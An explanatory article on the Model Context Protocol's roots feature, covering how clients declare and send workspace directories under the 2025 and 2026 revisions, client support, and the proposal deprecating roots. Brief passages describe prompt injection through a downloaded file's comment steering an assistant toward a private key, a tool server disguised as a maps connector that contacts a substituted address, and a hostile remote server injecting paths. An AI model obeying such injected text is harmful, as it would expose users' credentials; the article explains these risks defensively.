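# Roots in the Model Context Protocol: advisory workspace boundaries for tool servers

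## Tool servers and the permissions they run with

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, that connects AI applications to servers, which are separate programs that supply a language model with data and tools. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted way for AI agents to reach outside resources, and *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted 21,097 listings of MCP servers across nine registries. Some of these servers are built to read and write files. For them, the protocol has a feature called roots, which lets an application name the directories a server should work in. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated roots, but according to the protocol's *Provide roots* guide, they will keep working on 2025-era connections for at least twelve months. How much a root can limit a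 server depends on what the server could do without one, which depends mostly on the operating system.

The example throughout is Ana, a programmer with a Linux laptop. Her current project, an online shop, is in `/home/ana/projects/shop`. Her SSH keys, the secret files she uses to log in to other computers, are in `/home/ana/.ssh`. She writes code in an editor that has an AI assistant. When the editor opens, it starts a filesystem server, a small program that runs under Ana's account and gives the assistant tools for reading and changing files.

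### One request, from question to answer

Ana's editor is the *host*, the application she works in. It runs the model, often by calling it over the network, and manages the connections to servers. The host contains a separate *client* to communicate with each server over MCP, so an editor with five servers has five clients. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how, in the July 2026 revision, this arrangement isolates servers from one another and from the conversation. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only the information it needs. This limits the messages a server receives, but not what it can find on the disk.

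Before Ana types anything, the client has sent the filesystem server a `tools/list` request. The reply contains, for each tool, a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of which arguments the tool takes), and the host passes these on to the model. Ana now asks why the checkout page ignores discount codes. The model has not seen the code, so instead of an answer it produces a *tool call*: the name of a tool, here `read_file`, together with arguments for it. The client sends the call to the server as a message in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format in which one program asks another to run a procedure:

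```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": {
      "path": "/home/ana/projects/shop/checkout.py"
    }
  }
}
```

The message follows the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) specifies for the 25 November 2025 revision. The July 2026 revision adds the protocol version and some client details to every request.

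The server asks the operating system to open the file at that path and sends the contents back under the same `id`. The client hands them to the host, the host adds them to the text in front of the model, and the model either answers Ana or makes another call. Bühler and colleagues describe a longer example of this loop, in which an agent documents source code. It reads the files through a filesystem server, looks up an unfamiliar programming interface through a second server that fetches web pages, and writes the finished documentation to the source directory. The loop ends when the model gives a final result or when the host stops it, for instance after too many calls.

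Ana never named `checkout.py`. The model chose the file and wrote the path in the message. Tools are "model-controlled" by design in both the current Model Context Protocol specification and the 2025 revision, which recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call. If the path is wrong, the server returns an error, which the client should pass to the model so that it can try again with different arguments. The message format would also accept `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a typical name for a private key, because both paths are strings that fit the schema. Any difference in how the two are handled has to come from the host, the server's own code or the operating system.

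### Local and remote servers

Ana's filesystem server is a *local server*, which means it runs on her own machine. Clients usually connect to local servers through the stdio transport. The client launches the server as a child process, writes messages to its standard input, and reads replies from its standard output, with one message per line. To end the connection, the client closes the input stream and waits for the server to exit. If it doesn't exit, the client can have the operating system kill it, as advised in the Model Context Protocol specification. The host therefore has complete control over whether the server runs, but much less control over what it does while running.

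A *remote server* runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP. For the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes the server as an independent process that has a single web address for MCP messages and can handle many clients at once. Ana's editor does not start such a server and cannot stop it.

A server's transport usually goes with its location, but a server on Ana's laptop could also listen for HTTP connections. File access depends on where the server runs and under which account, not on its transport.

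### What a local server may open

When one program starts another, the new process normally runs under the same user account. Each time a process tries to open a file, the operating system checks that account against the file's access settings and allows or refuses the attempt. *Process permissions* are what the operating system lets a running program read and write, which is normally everything its user can.

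Suppose the filesystem server tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. Private keys are usually readable only by their owner, which keeps out other people with accounts on the laptop. But the server runs as Ana, so the operating system lets it open the file. This access doesn't depend on a tool call, so the server can read files as soon as it starts, before the model has asked for anything.

Bühler and colleagues describe this as common practice: many servers run as subprocesses of the agent, inherit its privileges and have no isolation, so a faulty or compromised one can read SSH keys. The protocol's maintainers do not dispute it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advise clients to warn users that servers run "with the same privileges as the client". In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* the maintainers go further. A malicious local server, they write,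 can already execute any code it likes "by virtue of being run", and the stdio transport in their software libraries "is not a sandbox". (A sandbox is a set of operating-system or virtual-machine restrictions that cuts a process's permissions below those of its user. Ana's editor does not use one.)

A tool's name and description are text that the server's developer wrote, and they don't limit what the tool can do. A server offering only `get_weather` could therefore do more than get the weather. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a server described as a Google Maps connector. One of its functions stores the genuine Google address, then assembles a different address from numeric character codes and contacts that one instead. The descriptions the model receives don't reveal the substitution. This is presumably why the current Model Context Protocol specification classes tools as "arbitrary code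 execution" and treats descriptions of their behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Even when a server is honest about what it does, users can't tell from its category whether it touches their files. Huang and colleagues sorted 4,806 servers by function, using the descriptions of their tools, and then checked which of them could handle files. They found that 787 servers (16.4%) had some ability to work with the filesystem although their function was something else. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is a coarse signal, because some of these servers have good reason to use files. For example, a server that gives a model long-term memory may save its notes to disk.

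Approving a call doesn't change the server's permissions either. If the editor asks Ana whether to allow `read_file` on `checkout.py` and she sensibly agrees after reading the request, the server process has exactly the same access to her files as it had before she clicked. Huang and colleagues note that this is generally true of local deployments. The user's response to the prompt determines whether a call goes ahead, but the process that carries it out keeps the user's full file permissions.

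### Least privilege

Whether all this access is a problem depends on how much of it the server needs. The standard test is *least privilege*, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, since a program can do harm only with the privileges it has. Least privilege also makes auditing easier, because when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it.

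The principle concerns what a program can do, even if it never does it. A filesystem server that has run for a year without opening `/home/ana/.ssh` still has the privilege to open it.

Ana's server needs read and write access to `/home/ana/projects/shop` to read and edit the shop's code. It also needs read access to its own program files and libraries so that it can load them. Huang and colleagues infer much the same minimal boundary for a tool, with read and write access to the working directory and read-only access to the server's program files and their dependencies. But Ana's server runs with all the permissions of her account, so it can also reach her keys, her other projects and any passwords saved in files she can read. By the 1975 definition, this is far more access than the job requires, even before anyone misuses it.

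### Naming a directory to a server

Ana might try to narrow the gap by having her editor tell the server where to work. In MCP the editor would do this with a `file://` address:

`file:///home/ana/projects/shop`

A file address starts with the scheme, `file:`, and two slashes, followed by an optional computer name. Ana's address omits the name, so the third slash begins the path. Kerwin (2017) explains in *RFC 8089*, the internet standard for these addresses, that the name allows a program on another system to detect that it cannot access the files. Under the standard, an address without a name is local, meaning that it refers to whichever machine interprets it.

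Ana's filesystem server runs on her laptop and finds her project at that address. A remote server that received the same address would look for `/home/ana/projects/shop` on its own disk, where there is probably no such directory or, worse, an unrelated one with the same path. Unless both machines have mounted the same network drive at the same place, a remote server can access only what the client or another program on Ana's laptop sends it. Directory boundaries therefore matter mainly for local servers.

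In MCP, each side lists the optional features it supports in *capability declarations*, and the editor's ability to name directories is one of these features. In the November 2025 revision, a client that supports roots must declare this when the connection opens, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025). In the July 2026 revision, clients attach their declarations to every request. The word "capability" is unfortunate here because in computer security it usually means something that confers access. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. In MCP, declaring support for roots only indicates that the client can answer questions about directories, and it doesn't change the server's process permissions.

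The Model Context Protocol specification also places obligations on clients and servers, using the words MUST and SHOULD as Bradner defines them in an older internet document, RFC 2119. MUST marks "an absolute requirement of the specification", while SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances. Under the current rules on tools, for example, servers MUST validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, while clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A server without access controls therefore does not comply, though an editor that never asks for confirmation may still comply if its developers had a good reason.

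The terms MUST and SHOULD define which programs conform to the standard, but nothing in the protocol stops a nonconforming program from running. The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles at the protocol level and leaves that work to the people who build hosts and servers.

Suppose Ana's editor declares support for roots and gives the filesystem server the address of her project, `shop`. This tells the server to work in `shop`, but it doesn't by itself keep the server out of `.ssh`, because the server still runs under Ana's account, which can read her keys.

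## How a client declares roots and tells servers of changes

Ana's editor sends the address of `shop` to the filesystem server only when the server asks for it. The client first declares that it can supply a list of roots, then the server requests the list, and only the client's answer contains any directories. Both the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions work this way. They differ in when a server can make its request and whether the client can announce a change, which affects how long a server may keep using a list that Ana has since changed.

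### The November 2025 revision

A connection under the revision of 25 November 2025 opens with a handshake. The client sends an `initialize` request, which includes its capability declarations:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 0,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": {
      "roots": { "listChanged": true }
    },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "ana-editor", "version": "1.0.0" }
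  }
}
```

A client that supports roots must declare this with a `roots` entry. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that sets `listChanged` to `true` must notify the server whenever the list of roots changes. A client can omit that field and still support roots, but then the server gets no notice of changes.

To get the directories themselves, the server sends the client a request:

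```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "roots/list" }
```

In a tool call the client sends the request and the server answers, so `roots/list` reverses the usual direction. It takes no arguments, which means that a server can't use it to ask whether one particular path belongs to Ana's workspace. The server gets the whole list or an error. For Ana's project the client answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
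  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "roots": [
      {
        "uri": "file:///home/ana/projects/shop",
        "name": "Online shop"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `uri` must be a `file://` address, so a client cannot use roots to point a server to a web page or a database. The `name` is optional and only for display. A root can be a directory or a single file, and a client can list several roots, for example when the front end and back end of a program are in separate directories.

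A server should check that the client has declared `roots` before requesting the list of roots. If the client doesn't support roots, it should answer the request with error -32601, the general JSON-RPC code for a method the receiver doesn't have. If it supports roots but has an internal error, it should return -32603. In both cases the server gets no list, and its own code determines what it does next.

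Now suppose Ana opens a second folder. Since her client declared `listChanged`, it must send this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/roots/list_changed" }
```

The message has no `id`, because notifications get no reply, and no list of roots, so the server cannot tell whether Ana opened or closed a folder, or which one. To find out, it has to send `roots/list` again, as the guide to roots for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library also explains, and replace its old list with the answer. If the server's developer hasn't written code to handle the notification, it has no effect.

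### The July 2026 revision

The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the 28 July 2026 revision describes the new design as stateless, meaning the server doesn't have to keep information between requests. The revision therefore drops the `initialize` handshake, and each request carries the client's declarations in a metadata block called `_meta`. The `roots` entry in that block is now an empty object because `listChanged` no longer exists.

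Servers can also no longer send requests of their own. A server that needed something in the middle of a call used to send the client a request while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the new pattern, in which the server ends the call with an `InputRequiredResult`, a reply that contains the server's questions instead of the finished result.

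Take the call from the previous section, in which the model wants to read `checkout.py`. The client sends `tools/call` with the id 2, and the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "workspace": { "method": "roots/list" }
    }
  }
}
```

The word `workspace` is a label that the server chose so that it can match the answer to the question. Request 2 is now over. The client puts the list together and sends the whole call again under a new id, with the answer attached:

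```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": {
      "path": "/home/ana/projects/shop/checkout.py"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "workspace": {
        "roots": [
          {
            "uri": "file:///home/ana/projects/shop",
            "name": "Online shop"
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
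      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ana-editor",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "roots": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The second message contains both the path and the list, so the server can process it without storing anything from the first. The server returns the file under id 3.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server reply with an `InputRequiredResult` only to a tool call, a request for a prompt template, or a request to read a resource (a piece of data that the server offers). A server therefore can't fetch the roots when it starts up or while it is idle, though it could under the November 2025 revision. It also must not include `roots/list` in the result if the client hasn't declared support for roots. A server that can't work without roots should return error -32021, which marks a missing client capability,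 according to *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info. If the client fails to put the list together, it doesn't need to report the error, because the server isn't waiting for a reply.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has no notification for changes to roots. The current page on roots mentions only that servers can request the list, while the older page also mentioned notices of changes. This is slightly surprising because, under the proposal that deprecated roots, the messages were supposed to stay the same during the deprecation period, but other changes in the same revision altered them.

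| | 25 November 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Client declares roots | Once, in `initialize` | In every request |
| Server requests the list | In a separate `roots/list` request | Inside its reply to a call |
| The original call | Stays open while the client answers | Ends, and the client repeats it with the list attached |
| Client does not support roots | Client returns error -32601 | Server must not send `roots/list` |
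| The list changes | Client sends a notification, and the server requests the list again | Client sends nothing, and the server gets the new list when it next asks |

Both flows are in use. The client in the official TypeScript library still opens connections with the 2025 handshake by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Other clients try the newer revision first. In a test by modelcontextprotocol.info on 26 October 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened with a July 2026 request to both test servers. When the older-style server refused it, Claude Code sent `initialize` with the November 2025 revision instead.

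The official libraries hide most of this from host developers. In the TypeScript library, one function that returns the list of roots can answer requests under both revisions. The Ruby client also repeats the call automatically once the developer has supplied such a function, as the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes. A developer might therefore not notice which flow a connection uses, at least until the list changes.

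### Closing a folder during a search

Suppose Ana's second open folder is `/home/ana/projects/payroll`, an old job for another customer, with real salaries in its test data. She opened it to copy a function. She then asks the assistant where the shop calculates discounts, and the model calls a tool that takes half a minute to search the contents of every file in both roots. Ten seconds into the search, Ana remembers the salaries and closes the `payroll` folder.

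Under the November 2025 revision, the server requested the list when the connection opened and has kept both roots in memory. The client sends `list_changed` as soon as Ana closes the folder. The server then sends `roots/list` and gets back only `shop`. On a single laptop this exchange should take milliseconds if the server reads incoming messages while it searches. A simpler server that handles one message at a time won't process the notification until the search ends twenty seconds later.

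Even a quick update doesn't stop the search, because the notification isn't tied to the running call. If the search code copied both roots at the start, it will continue through `payroll` and may pass lines containing salaries to the model. To stop early, the server would have to check each file against its current list of roots just before opening it. Another tool call can also arrive in the brief gap between the notification and the new list. It would be safer for the server to hold that call until it has the new list, but the specification doesn't require this.

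The protocol's Ruby library may add a further delay. Its documentation requires every `roots/list` request to be associated with a request from the client. A notification isn't a request, so on a strict reading the server would have to wait for the next tool call before fetching the new list.

All of this assumes that the client sends the notification and the server acts on it. Otherwise the server keeps both roots until it requests the list again or the connection closes. Ana leaves her editor open all day, so `payroll` could remain on the server's list until she goes home.

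Under the July 2026 revision, the server receives both roots attached to the repeated search call. When Ana closes `payroll`, the client has no message for reporting the change, so the search uses the old list for its remaining twenty seconds. Checking each file before opening it doesn't help, because the server has no newer list to check against. If Ana had closed the folder before the client put its answer together, the list would have contained only `shop`.

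A server that requests the roots on every call, rather than caching them, will get the correct list on the next call and never use an old list after the call it came with. This approach is arguably more dependable than the November 2025 arrangement because it doesn't rely on anyone handling a notification, but the client has to send every tool call twice.

A server can avoid the extra messages by saving the list from one call and reusing it in later ones. The November 2025 specification advises servers to "cache root information appropriately", which makes sense when clients can notify them that the list has changed. The Model Context Protocol page for the newer revision repeats the advice word for word, although that revision removed the notification, and it sets no time limit. The retry rules don't forbid a server to remember the answer. They say that the server's questions affect only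 the repeated call, and that the client must not use them for any other request. A server that asked once in the morning and never again would still have `payroll` on its list in the evening, even if the user had closed the folder.

An old list can also come back with the call itself. A tool might need the roots and then Ana's permission to overwrite a file, so the client has to send the call three times. A server that keeps no memory between attempts can store what it already has in `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged and may not interpret. If the server stores the roots there and Ana closes `payroll` while the permission box is on her screen, the client sends the old list back when she clicks "OK". The Model Context Protocol rules recommend putting a short expiry time in `requestState`, which limits how old the list can get, but requesting the roots again in the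 last round would be safer.

### Which directories real clients send

The protocol leaves the choice of directories to the host, and hosts choose differently. Claude Code answers `roots/list` with the directory in which the user started the session, plus any other working directories the user has added through a command-line option, a command during the session or a setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends `list_changed` when this set changes.

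Claude Code also sets an environment variable, `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR`, to the project's main directory for each local server it starts. The variable stays the same when the user adds or removes directories, so Anthropic tells developers to use `roots/list` instead if their server limits its own file access to a set of directories. This advice conflicts with the July 2026 revision, under which new implementations should not adopt roots.

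In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, how roots are supplied depends on which component connects to the server. The editor's own MCP client sends servers the folders open in the workspace and notifies them of changes. But VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes this as the behaviour of the Local harness, an older component for running AI sessions that Microsoft will remove in February 2027. Its replacement, the Copilot harness, can connect to servers directly, and the folders open in the editor don't determine which roots it supplies over a direct connection. Server developers therefore have to check what the client declares and returns. If Ana used VS Code with a direct connection, closing `payroll` in the editor might not change the list of roots.

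Microsoft says that Visual Studio, a separate product, uses roots to tell servers which folders are in the current solution. "Solution" is Visual Studio's term for a group of related projects.

Both revisions of the specification say that clients should ask for the user's consent before exposing roots to a server. In practice, opening or adding a folder seems to count as consent. The VS Code documentation describes an approval step for each server that requests use of the client's model, but none for roots. Claude Code can show a server's questions to the user only in interactive terminal sessions, but it answers `roots/list` "everywhere", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by modelcontextprotocol.info. So it evidently doesn't wait for permission when no user is at the keyboard. Sharing roots with a local server probably reveals little, since a process running under Ana's account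 can find her folders anyway. But the list may be a remote server's only source for the names of her directories.

A declaration of support doesn't prove that the host uses roots. The client in the official Go library always declares `roots` with `listChanged`, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, so a server can get this declaration from a host whose developer never set a root. In tests by modelcontextprotocol.info, the official Python client declared roots only when the application had supplied a function to answer the request. In the same tests, Claude Code sent `listChanged: true` even under the July 2026 revision, where the field has no meaning and servers should ignore it.

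### How many clients support roots

The best available count of clients that support roots comes from *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list on the official Model Context Protocol site. On 25 May 2026, it contained 113 clients. All supported tools, but only nine (8%) supported roots: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, ECA, fast-agent, goose, mcp-agent, VS Code with GitHub Copilot, and VT Code. The proposal to deprecate roots cites the site's feature matrix as evidence of low adoption.

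The figure is rough because developers submit their own entries, and some may be out of date. The list also doesn't show whether a client sends change notifications, and it counts VS Code the same as a one-person project. Coding tools are overrepresented among the nine, and a filesystem server is most useful in these hosts, so the share of users with access to roots could be well above 8%. On 26 October 2026, modelcontextprotocol.info checked the documentation of five coding tools and found that three (Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code) listed support for roots. The pages for Zed and Gemini CLI didn't mention roots, and the official list doesn't include roots among either tool's features.

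Even so, a server developer can't rely on roots. According to the May 2026 list, a server that got its directories only from roots would receive none from 104 of the 113 clients.

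## What the specification asks of servers, and why roots were deprecated

When a client supports roots, the server receives a list of directories and must decide how to use it. Ana's filesystem server has received one entry, `/home/ana/projects/shop`. People who write about MCP have treated such an entry as anything from a suggestion to an enforced restriction, and the maintainers described roots differently before and after July 2026.

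### Hints, boundaries and permissions

A list of directories could work in four ways, which differ in what happens if the server tries to open Ana's private key in `/home/ana/.ssh`, outside the root.

If the root is a *relevance hint*, it only indicates where the useful files probably are, so a server that opens the key breaks no rule.

If the root is an *advisory boundary*, the client asks the server to stay inside `shop`, but nothing outside the server enforces the request, so the server can still open the key.

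With an *enforced boundary*, the attempt fails whatever the server's code does, because another component blocks the access. For example, the operating system would block it if the editor had started the server in a sandbox that contained only `shop` and the server's own program files.

A *permission grant* gives a program access that it didn't have before. Ana's account can already read the key, so a test of whether roots are permission grants needs a file that her account can't read. Suppose her colleague Ben keeps private notes under his own account on the laptop, and Ana's editor names `/home/ben/notes` as a root. If roots were permission grants, her server could now read Ben's notes.

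The server can open the key but not the notes, and the list of roots doesn't affect either result. A root is therefore neither an enforced boundary nor a permission grant. Experiments on the laptop can't show whether it is an advisory boundary or a relevance hint, because the operating system treats both alike and the answer depends on what servers are supposed to do under the specification.

Whether a boundary is enforced also depends on which program it is meant to limit. If a server checks the path in every tool call and returns an error for anything outside its roots, the limit is enforced on the model, which can use the tool only by sending requests. The limit is still advisory for the server's own code, because a different version could skip the check. This difference matters for *prompt injection*, in which text the model reads leads it to follow an outsider's instructions. If a comment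 in a downloaded file got Ana's assistant to request her private key, a server that correctly checked its roots would refuse, but the roots would not protect the key from a malicious server.

### From "boundaries" to "informational guidance"

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated 5 November 2024, introduced roots as "the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem". The revision of 25 November 2025 opened its page on roots with the same sentence. The revision of 28 July 2026 has a new opening, but most of the rules further down the page are the same.

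| | Revision of 25 November 2025 | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What roots do | "define the boundaries" of where servers can operate | inform servers about files "the client considers relevant" |
| Relation to access | help servers understand which files "they have access to" | "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" |
| Enforcement by the protocol | Not mentioned | Expressly ruled out |
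| Rules for servers | SHOULD respect root boundaries and check all paths against the roots | The same |
| Rules for clients | MUST "implement proper access controls", among other duties | The same |

The older opening reads almost like a permission grant because it describes what servers "have access to", but the rules below it support only an advisory boundary. A SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, so a server could comply with the November 2025 revision and still read outside its roots. For example, if `checkout.py` crashed inside a library installed in `/usr/lib/python3`, a server could reasonably open the library's source to explain the error, but opening Ana's private key would be hard to justify.

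A root is an advisory boundary under both revisions. The July 2026 opening corrects the false impression that roots are enforced, but taken alone it describes only a relevance hint, and a developer might conclude that a server can open any file. Servers still SHOULD "respect root boundaries", and the page still suggests a project picker in which users select the directories "the server should have access to".

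The clients' duty to "implement proper access controls" is harder to interpret. Ana's editor doesn't run the server's code and isn't involved when the server opens a file, so it is not obvious what the editor is supposed to control. The phrase could refer to any of these:

- **The list itself.** The editor can decide which directories each server hears about. It could refuse to name `.ssh` as a root, or name `payroll` only to a server that needs it.
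- **Tool calls.** The editor could read the `path` argument in each call and hold back any call that points outside the roots. This would limit the model, but not what the server does unprompted. It also requires the editor to know which arguments are paths.
- **The server process.** Since the editor starts local servers, it could start them in a sandbox. That would be an enforced boundary.

The duty most plausibly means controlling the list, though neither revision settles the matter. The other three duties in the same group concern the list: clients MUST expose only roots with appropriate permissions, validate the addresses to prevent path traversal (the use of `..` to climb out of a directory), and monitor whether the roots remain accessible. The duty also applies to clients of remote servers, and those clients cannot restrict the servers' processes. If it required a sandbox for local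 servers, many existing hosts would violate it, since hosts commonly run servers with the user's full privileges, as Bühler and colleagues describe.

The page uses MUST, its strictest word, for the client's obligations and the weaker SHOULD for the server's, which is a little odd because the server, not the client, opens the files.

### The official case for SHOULD

*Understanding MCP clients*, a Model Context Protocol guide for developers, describes roots as "a coordination mechanism between clients and servers, not a security boundary". It explains that the specification uses the weaker word, SHOULD, when asking servers to respect roots "because servers run code the client cannot control". Security has to come from the operating system, through file permissions, sandboxing or both.

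The guide's content predates the July 2026 rewording, because it still describes the change notifications that revision removed. It can't be older than May 2025, because one of its examples names a model version from that month. An earlier version, which the MCP directory Glama still hosts, said that roots guide servers to the relevant directories "while maintaining security boundaries". The maintainers therefore seem to have dropped the security claim from their guide before changing the specification to match.

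Their reason for choosing SHOULD is only partly convincing. Clients can't control how a server handles tool inputs either, yet under the specification servers MUST validate them. The client's lack of control explains why it can't rely on servers to follow a rule, whether the rule uses SHOULD or MUST. With a MUST, a server that read Ana's private key would clearly violate the standard, but the rule wouldn't prevent it from reading the key. A better reason is probably that some servers, like the one that opens a library's source, have legitimate work outside the roots.

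The guide is more persuasive on when roots are useful. It recommends them when users trust or have vetted the server and understand that roots are advisory, and when the goal is "preventing accidents rather than stopping malicious behavior". For example, Ana might ask the assistant to delete old test reports from the shop, and the model might confuse two projects and send a path in `payroll`. A server that checks its roots will return an error instead of deleting the payroll files. An advisory boundary is enough here because nobody is hostile, as long as the server's list is up to date and its check has no bugs.

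The guide goes slightly further, suggesting that advanced users configure roots by hand, for instance to exclude "directories with financial records". If Ana leaves `payroll` off the list, a well-behaved server will stay out of it. But this doesn't change whether the server process can read the directory, so it won't protect salary data from a server she doesn't trust.

### Roots presented as a security control

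Other publishers have described roots as offering protection that the maintainers say they don't provide. Adobe's *Using roots to enforce scope* (2026) tells readers to configure roots "as strict security boundaries". It advises pointing roots only at directories that a tool needs, leaving out places that hold credentials or source code, and reviewing the list whenever a new tool is added. This advice also makes sense for an advisory boundary, because a server that respects a shorter list has less room for mistakes.

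But Adobe also recommends separate roots for different tools, so that a defect in one "does not automatically grant access to unrelated data". This relies on each server checking paths correctly. Suppose Ana runs two servers, one with `shop` as its root and the other with `payroll`. If the model sends the shop server a bad path, a correct check will catch it, but if the check itself is defective, the server can read `payroll`, because both servers run under her account. Adobe's claim would still hold if its product enforced the separation some other way, but the guide doesn't mention one.

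A root is a line of text that anyone can type, and the operating system never checks it, so naming Ben's notes as a root doesn't give a server access to them. Roots therefore aren't capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, which are unforgeable tickets, although Prefactor's glossary entry *MCP Roots* (2026) calls them "a form of capability-based access control" that limits what a server can read.

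Treating a root as a permission grant can create a weakness on a remote server. Suppose a company's server gives each client access to whatever directories the client lists as roots. A client could then send `file:///`, the top of the server's own disk, and request any file the server's account can read. The company needs to decide what its clients may read before it considers any list they send.

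Some of this confusion comes from the specification and the official documentation, not just from careless vendors. For more than a year and a half, the specification referred to the files servers "have access to", and parts of the documentation are still out of date. The Ruby library's documentation still includes the line that roots "define the boundaries of where a server can operate", beside the deprecation notice. In the TypeScript library's guide, the maintainers call a root "a boundary for its file operations".

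### The proposal to deprecate roots

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. In SEP-2577, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, dated 14 April 2026, Van Gent (2026) proposed retiring three features that participants in a core contributors' meeting had identified as having the least adoption for their complexity. Sampling lets a server request text from the client's model, and logging lets it send log messages through the protocol. The proposal has reached final status, and the July 2026 revision put it into effect. Van Gent gives three reasons for deprecating roots.

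The first is low adoption: few clients implement roots and few servers rely on them. The count of nine clients out of 113 supports the claim about clients. Even one of those nine, Cursor, had problems. In an April 2025 forum post, *Mcp client does not support `roots/list`*, a user showed that it declared support for roots on connecting and then answered the request for them with "Method not found". Van Gent gives no figure for servers, and one would be hard to get. SEP-2596, the policy on how features enter and leave the specification, accepts negligible adoption as grounds for deprecation, but acknowledges that the project has "no shared telemetry today" and has to rely on what library maintainers report.

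Van Gent's next complaint is that the semantics are vague. Servers don't have to respect roots, "which reduces their utility". This is fair, and it may also explain some of the low adoption, since a client developer gains little from supplying a list that servers can ignore. The proposal describes roots as "informational guidance", in quotation marks, but the phrase isn't on the November 2025 page. It appears on the July 2026 page, in the revision that clarified the semantics and deprecated roots.

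Finally, Van Gent argues that servers have other, "more explicit" ways to learn their directories. The path can be an argument of the tool call or part of a resource's address, or the user can set it in advance in the server's configuration or an environment variable. None of these is a standard way for a client to tell any server which folders are open now, and the TypeScript guide says that "nothing replaces" the deprecated request. Similarly, *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, from the notes for the independent MCP library mcpkit, advises developers who use the library's function for checking paths against roots to move to their own application's conventions rather than a standard replacement.

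By contrast, the Agent Client Protocol, a related standard that connects code editors to AI agents, expanded its support for workspace roots that spring. It had previously let an editor name only one main working directory. According to the proposal to allow more, without a standard field, clients and agents "must rely on implementation-specific conventions". The Agent Client Protocol (2026) project declared the new field for additional workspace roots stable on 1 June, less than seven weeks after the date of Van Gent's proposal. The two cases aren't quite the same, since an agent that edits a whole codebase needs to know the workspace more than a typical MCP server does. Still, the project evidently considered private conventions a poor substitute for a shared list.

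The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body to which Anthropic handed over MCP, said in a commentary on the release candidate that the deprecations "might surprise people, especially Roots", because roots were one of the early ideas that helped define workspace boundaries.

Van Gent considered two alternatives. Moving the features into optional extensions would have kept them available, but the official libraries would have had to behave as if roots didn't exist unless both sides enabled the extension, and adding that logic across several protocol versions would have been error-prone. Removing the features immediately would have disrupted programs that use roots.

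### Does deprecation make servers safer?

Van Gent claims that deprecating the three features has a "net positive" effect on security. In the case of roots, the argument is that the list reveals part of the user's filesystem. Without it, a server has less information for attempting path traversal or reaching files outside the intended boundaries.

This gain is close to zero for a local server, which can find Ana's folders without the list. The argument is stronger for a remote server, which may depend on roots to learn where her projects are. A hostile remote server could put a real path into an injected instruction and try to get the model to read that file through the local filesystem server. Removing roots would stop the remote server from learning paths this way, but if its tools then take the directory as a parameter, as the migration advice suggests, it still receives the same path.

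Removing roots could also weaken protection against accidents. Suppose Ana's server gets its limits only from roots, and a future version of her editor stops sending them. The server's developer could have it refuse to work, use a fixed list from its configuration, or run without limits. A fixed list would still protect against accidents, but it wouldn't change when Ana closes `payroll`. Without limits, the model's mistaken request to delete files in `payroll` would succeed. Van Gent writes that "no new security concerns are introduced by deprecation". This is reasonable for the deprecation period, when servers can still request roots, but it doesn't address what servers will do after removal.

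The overall claim may still be true because it covers all three features. Van Gent considers sampling the most security-sensitive because it gives servers a way to reach the client's model, and most of the expected benefit probably comes from that feature.

A stronger security argument is that roots can give developers false confidence. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, warns that assuming a path is safe because it lies inside the roots a client sent "blurs the security boundary". Park wants the policy to be clear from the request and the server's configuration alone, and suggests enforcing it in the host, a gateway or a sandbox. Descriptions like Adobe's and Prefactor's indicate that this false confidence exists, and retiring roots may push some developers to look for a proper control. However, Park also describes the result as a policy that "the MCP server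 itself enforces". Such a policy can restrain the model, but the server's own code can ignore it just as it can ignore a root.

### When roots can be removed

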